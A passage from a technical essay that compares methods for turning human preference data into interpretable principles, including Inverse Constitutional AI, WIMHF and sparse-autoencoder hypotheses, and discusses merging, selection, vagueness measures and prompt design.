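| AlpacaEval, reversed choices | 66.4 | 70.0 | 40.8 | 72.1 |

Testing clearly matters. Without it, the program drew principles at random from the clusters, and agreement fell by 23 to 53 points. Merging made no clear difference, since none of the four gaps is much larger than its standard error. (The paper's prose gives a different pattern of gains and losses from its table. These are the table's figures.)

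The researchers suggest that repeating a principle can help when a model tends not to follow it, as GPT-4o might with a principle that favors worse answers. They still recommend merging because it saves computation and makes the list easier to read. If they are right about repetition, a constitution with duplicates can score higher than one without, so agreement can't show whether a list is redundant.

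The published constitutions also contain duplicates that remained after merging. In the best-performing one for group A, three of the five principles are about conciseness: "is concise and to the point", "is concise and directly addresses the user's concern" and "provides a direct, concise answer". A fourth is about reducing repetition. All four could easily have been one principle, which would have freed three places for others.

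### How a specific concept gets lost

Merging can also remove the concept a developer most wants. Suppose a cluster of 20 proposals contains 15 versions of "engages the user", three about a friendly tone, and two of "ends with a question to the user". These can plausibly belong together, since a closing question is one way to engage someone. But if the program keeps one proposal at random, it has only a 10% chance of keeping one about questions, and it never tests the proposals it discards.

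Other ways of merging can also discard specific concepts that the proposer found. If a language model names the cluster after reading the proposals nearest its centre, it will probably read only versions of "engages the user". If it summarises all 20, it needs wording that fits most of them, which again favours the broad description.

Using more clusters would help. Findeis and colleagues warn that setting the number too low may leave good principles untested, but that a higher number leaves more duplicates to remove later. It would be safer to test every proposal first and then merge those that get nearly the same labels. "Engages the user" and "ends with a question to the user" would get different labels on most responses, so both would be kept. This requires more labelling, although Findeis and colleagues reduce the number of model calls by testing several principles in each one.

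The final selection favours breadth as well. Divided by the number of pairs, correct votes minus incorrect votes equals relevance × (2 × accuracy − 1), where relevance is the share of pairs to which the principle applies. This is the separability score again. Findeis and colleagues tested a hand-picked set of possible biases on 7,490 PRISM pairs, so it is possible to calculate how the standard selection would have treated them:

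| "Select the response that …" | Relevance | Accuracy | Score | Standard selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" | 96.9% | 57.7% | 0.149 | Ranks first of the three |
| "provides a numbered list format" | 17.7% | 71.6% | 0.076 | Ranks second |
| "uses more formal language" | 5.4% | 61.9% | 0.013 | Dropped, below 10% relevance |

The principle about numbered lists is much more accurate when it applies, but the one about length ranks higher. The 10% rule removes the principle about formal language, even though that principle applies to about 400 pairs and its accuracy is almost five standard errors above chance. Inverse Constitutional AI introduced the rule to remove principles that are too specific to generalise. This makes sense for a sample of 65 pairs, where 5% would be only three pairs. In a dataset of thousands, a minimum number of pairs would be better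 than a minimum share.

### Ten principles against ten features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* compares its own method, WIMHF, with Inverse Constitutional AI on five preference datasets. The comparison uses the published code with its original settings, except that it takes ten principles per dataset instead of five. The paper reports the same trend with five. It then counts how many concepts significantly predict preference with length held constant, first using each method's ten concepts alone and then using all 20 in a joint regression, which shows whether a concept adds anything to the other method's list.

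| Dataset | WIMHF, alone | Inverse Constitutional AI, alone | WIMHF, joint | Inverse Constitutional AI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total, out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

WIMHF did better overall, most clearly on Reddit and Community Alignment. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the methods tied when tested alone. In the joint regression, however, all eight of the other method's principles stayed significant, compared with only four of WIMHF's features. This may be partly because WIMHF's list for that dataset contains near-duplicates about fulfilling harmful requests.

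WIMHF reports that Inverse Constitutional AI's principles tended to be general, such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity" on LMArena and "directly answers the user's question with specifics" on Community Alignment. None of the LMArena principles captured users' preference for unsafe answers or for Markdown formatting. On Community Alignment, the method tended to miss specific dislikes, such as a dislike of recommendations about sustainability or luxury.

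These examples are more informative than the counts, because the test favours WIMHF in two ways. First, WIMHF picks its ten features by how well they predict preference with length held constant, which is nearly what the test measures. Inverse Constitutional AI doesn't control for length, so several of its ten principles can reflect length differences that the regression then removes. Second, the regression seems to use different inputs for the two methods. For Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model labelled the pairs for each principle, so the regression tests the principle as written. For WIMHF, it apparently used the features' activations, which matched their descriptions only loosely (average fidelity 0.33). A WIMHF feature can therefore be significant even if its description is vague or partly wrong. A fairer test would use the same judge to label the pairs for both methods.

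The list of missed concepts also doesn't show that the proposer failed to suggest them. When Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidates instead of keeping five, they found that users of Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) preferred numbered lists. That principle applied to 45.5% of the pairs and matched users' preferences in 62.3% of those. This suggests that at least some specific concepts get lost in selection, though it isn't proof, because the two studies used different releases of the data and probably different models. WIMHF also produces general concepts. One of its strongest features on Community Alignment is for direct, practical suggestions, which is close to the principle that the WIMHF paper cites as too general.

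### Summaries, clusters and a sparse autoencoder

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compares two ways of merging with a method that starts from numerical features. Both baselines use a language model to list the differences between responses to the same prompt, as VibeCheck's proposer does. They then reduce the list in different ways:

- The summarising baseline condenses the differences from 100 prompts at a time, then turns those summaries into at most ten hypotheses.
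- The clustering baseline sorts all the differences into ten clusters. For each cluster, a language model reads the five differences nearest the centre and writes one sentence about their common theme.

The third method counts how often each of about 61,500 autoencoder features appears in each set of responses. It takes the 200 features whose frequencies differ most between the sets, has a language model describe them again from examples, and prompts for at most ten hypotheses based on them. A judge then checks every hypothesis from all three methods on every response.

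The researchers compared Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other models, a fine-tuned model with its original, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a prompt about being evaluated or deployed. On average, the autoencoder's hypotheses had larger differences in frequency than those from the pure language-model methods. In the comparisons with nine other models, more of the autoencoder's hypotheses passed verification, and together they covered more of what was distinctive about the target model. In the simpler comparisons, the methods did about equally well on both measures. The pure language-model methods cost two to eight times as much as the autoencoder.

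The researchers observe that the autoencoder's hypotheses were more specific, such as asking a clarifying question, while the language models focused on higher-level qualities, such as "flawed reasoning". Kempf and colleagues saw the same contrast between the two kinds of method. The top finding for Grok-4 was that it clarifies ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other models and invites further interaction 46 points more often.

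Summarising alone doesn't seem to make concepts vague, because the autoencoder method also ends with a summary by a language model. For each feature, its summariser gets a description, one text in which the feature is active and one in which it isn't. The summariser is also told to make its hypotheses "specific, focused, and distinct from each other", and told that it needn't fill all ten places. The summarising baseline's final prompt also requires specific hypotheses, but it doesn't require distinct ones or include a contrasting text for each difference. An earlier prompt, which both baselines share, includes "Reasoning" and "Accuracy" as example categories, which may lead directly to answers like "flawed reasoning". The clustering baseline has to produce ten labels, however many real differences there are.

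A useful next experiment would be to give the baselines the autoencoder method's final prompt, with contrasting examples for each difference. If their hypotheses became as specific as the autoencoder method's, the prompt would explain more of that specificity than the autoencoder.

In a simpler test with known answers, the autoencoder had no clear advantage over GPT-5. The task was to recover the genre of film descriptions or the tone of rewritten chatbot responses, and GPT-5 graded each answer's similarity to the correct one from 0 to 1. The autoencoder averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones, while GPT-5, asked for a single sentence about the main difference, averaged 0.90 and 0.78. The autoencoder's score seems to count only the closest of its five top features, which would give it more chances to be right.

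### Measuring vagueness

Filtering out vague concepts requires a numerical score. There are at least five candidates, and a bad description can score well on any of them.

The simplest test for vague concepts is agreement between judges, which VibeCheck's filter uses. Agreement can be high because two similar language models apply "clear" in the same way, which might differ from how a person reading the list would apply it.

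Fidelity is stricter because the judge's labels have to match a feature's activations, not just another judge's labels. But it doesn't apply to a concept that a language model proposed directly, because that concept has no corresponding feature.

A developer can also count how many unrelated texts the concept fits. If "engages the user" fits 60% of responses from models outside the comparison, and "ends with a question to the user" fits 10%, the first is much less specific. This measure is easy to compute with a verifier, but it penalises common properties as well as vague ones. For example, "is written in complete sentences" is clear but fits nearly every response.

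The most direct test is to give a reader the description and four responses, one of which the verifier has marked as a match, and ask the reader to find the match. Over 20 rounds, someone who guesses will get five right on average, and nine or more only about 4% of the time. The other three responses should resemble the match in topic and length, so that the reader has to use the description. Success shows that people and the verifier understand the concept in the same way, but not that the concept distinguishes the two models.

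Finally, a judge can rate the wording of each concept with a rubric, for instance from 1 for "better" to 5 for a property that a reader could point to in the text. Because the judge doesn't read any responses, this takes very little compute, but the judge can't detect when a precise concept describes something that isn't in the responses.

The toolkit paper's film and tone examples show that a fluent description can be far from the true difference. For responses rewritten in an imaginative tone, one of the features with a large difference was described as "Groups gathering to share stories and experiences, especially in atmospheric or mysterious contexts". This description would probably score well on a rubric, but its similarity to the true difference was 0. The feature descriptions came from a different collection of chats, so the researchers had a language model rewrite the top 200 when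 they compared real models.

Asking people whether a concept is clear doesn't solve this problem. The outside researchers who rated WIMHF's features as interpretable did not have to apply them to responses, so it is unclear whether their decisions would have matched the activations. People probably find it easier to recognise that a concept is readable than to notice that they would apply it differently from someone else.

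Checks like these become harder as the number of concepts grows. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, reduced hundreds of millions of free-form tags to just over 33,000 named concepts, which they used to train a language model. That is too many names for people to check each one against its texts, so they ran a human study on a sample and examined how far annotators agreed and how coherent the concepts were. A developer with 30 candidates can have people check all of them.

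### A penalty for overlap and vagueness

Once a developer has chosen the measures, a single formula can combine them:

adjusted score = |separability score| − λ × overlap − μ × vagueness

Overlap is the largest correlation, ignoring the sign, between the concept's labels and those of any concept already on the list, so "shorter" counts as a duplicate of "longer". Vagueness is 1 minus Cohen's kappa. The weights λ and μ control how much each penalty counts.

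In the running example with 100 response pairs, suppose "longer" is already on the list. The overlap of 0.81 for "more detailed" follows from the earlier counts, where A was longer in 67 of the 70 pairs in which it was more detailed. The closing question has a correlation of −0.17 with length. Some of the other numbers are new and invented.

| Candidate | Separability | Overlap | Vagueness | Adjusted score, both weights 0.4 | Adjusted score, both weights 0.7 |
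|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "more helpful" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| "more detailed" | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.21 |
| "ends with a question to the user" | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

With weights of 0.4, the penalty doesn't change the order, and "more helpful" still comes first. The question overtakes it when the weights reach about 0.55, and at 0.7 the question is the only candidate with a positive score. The data don't determine which weight is right, so a developer who tunes it until the list looks good is choosing the concepts by hand.

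Higher weights create a different problem. Suppose a fourth candidate, "explains the word 'plagiarism'", favours A in two of the 100 pairs and applies to no others. Its separability score is only 0.02, but the judges agree on it perfectly and its overlap with "longer" is about 0.07. With weights of 1, it scores −0.05 and the closing question scores −0.11, so the plagiarism concept wins. The penalty doesn't distinguish a concept that is precise and useful from one that is precise because it describes almost nothing.

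A minimum separability score would remove the plagiarism concept, but it would also remove the harmful financial advice in Kempf and colleagues' comparison. Narrow findings can matter even when they look silly. In the training data for the model Tulu-3, the autoencoder method linked certain maths prompts to responses containing "I hope it is correct", a link the language-model baseline didn't find. The researchers then showed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, and sometimes used it on coding questions with the same format. Testing concepts on new prompts is a better protection against trivia, because only real habits will show up again.

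The vagueness penalty can also discard concepts that are broad but true. If model A answers in English and model B in French, "is written in English" is the whole difference. A vagueness score that counts how many unrelated texts a concept fits would penalise it heavily, because it fits almost every text in an English collection. The overlap penalty also depends on the order in which concepts are added. If "more detailed" had been added before "longer", the formula would have penalised "longer", which is easier to check and probably more useful.

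For these reasons, reporting the separate numbers is usually better than combining them. A reader who sees "more helpful" with a score of 0.70 and a kappa of 0.14 can tell what is wrong. Developers who need an automatic cut-off could use the penalty to decide which candidates a person reviews first, without deleting the rest.

### Telling the proposer to be specific

Merging and filtering would matter less if the proposer wrote specific concepts to begin with. Findeis and colleagues prompted for specific rules when working with data from two Chatbot Arena users, who had rated only 9 and 12 pairs. They told the model not to write generic rules such as "select the more useful sample", and to write rules of the form "select x over y if z", tied to the topic of the pair.

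Some of the resulting principles were specific and others were generic. The best-performing constitution for one user consisted of three narrow principles, about avoiding anachronisms, leaving out comments on how people perceive exercise, and giving context for the word "plagiarism". With so few pairs, each principle may describe just one or two conversations, and the researchers had no other pairs from that user to test them on. The median and worst constitutions for the same user began with "provides a detailed and clear explanation" and "provides a clear and accurate explanation", both generic rules of the kind the prompt forbids. The same set-up produced the three principles about concise answers for the PRISM groups.

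Instructions against overlap seem to have similar limits, since VibeCheck still returned three findings about length. Fixing the length of the list creates another difficulty. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a constitution of strategies for changing prompts. They tell it that the strategies shouldn't overlap, but also fix their number. If there are only six good strategies and the list has ten places, the model has to invent something to follow both instructions. Allowing a shorter list, as the autoencoder method's prompt does, avoids this conflict.

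Findeis and colleagues did not run the ordinary prompt on the same two users, so we can't tell from their results how much difference the instruction to be specific made. A direct test would run four versions on the same response pairs, with only that instruction, only a vagueness filter, both, or neither. Each version should start with the same number of candidates, because a filter given more candidates has more to choose from. The developer could then count the distinct concepts that separate new pairs and that readers can match to the right texts. Each version would need several runs, since even with one prompt and one user, the constitutions ranged from "plagiarism" to "clear and accurate".
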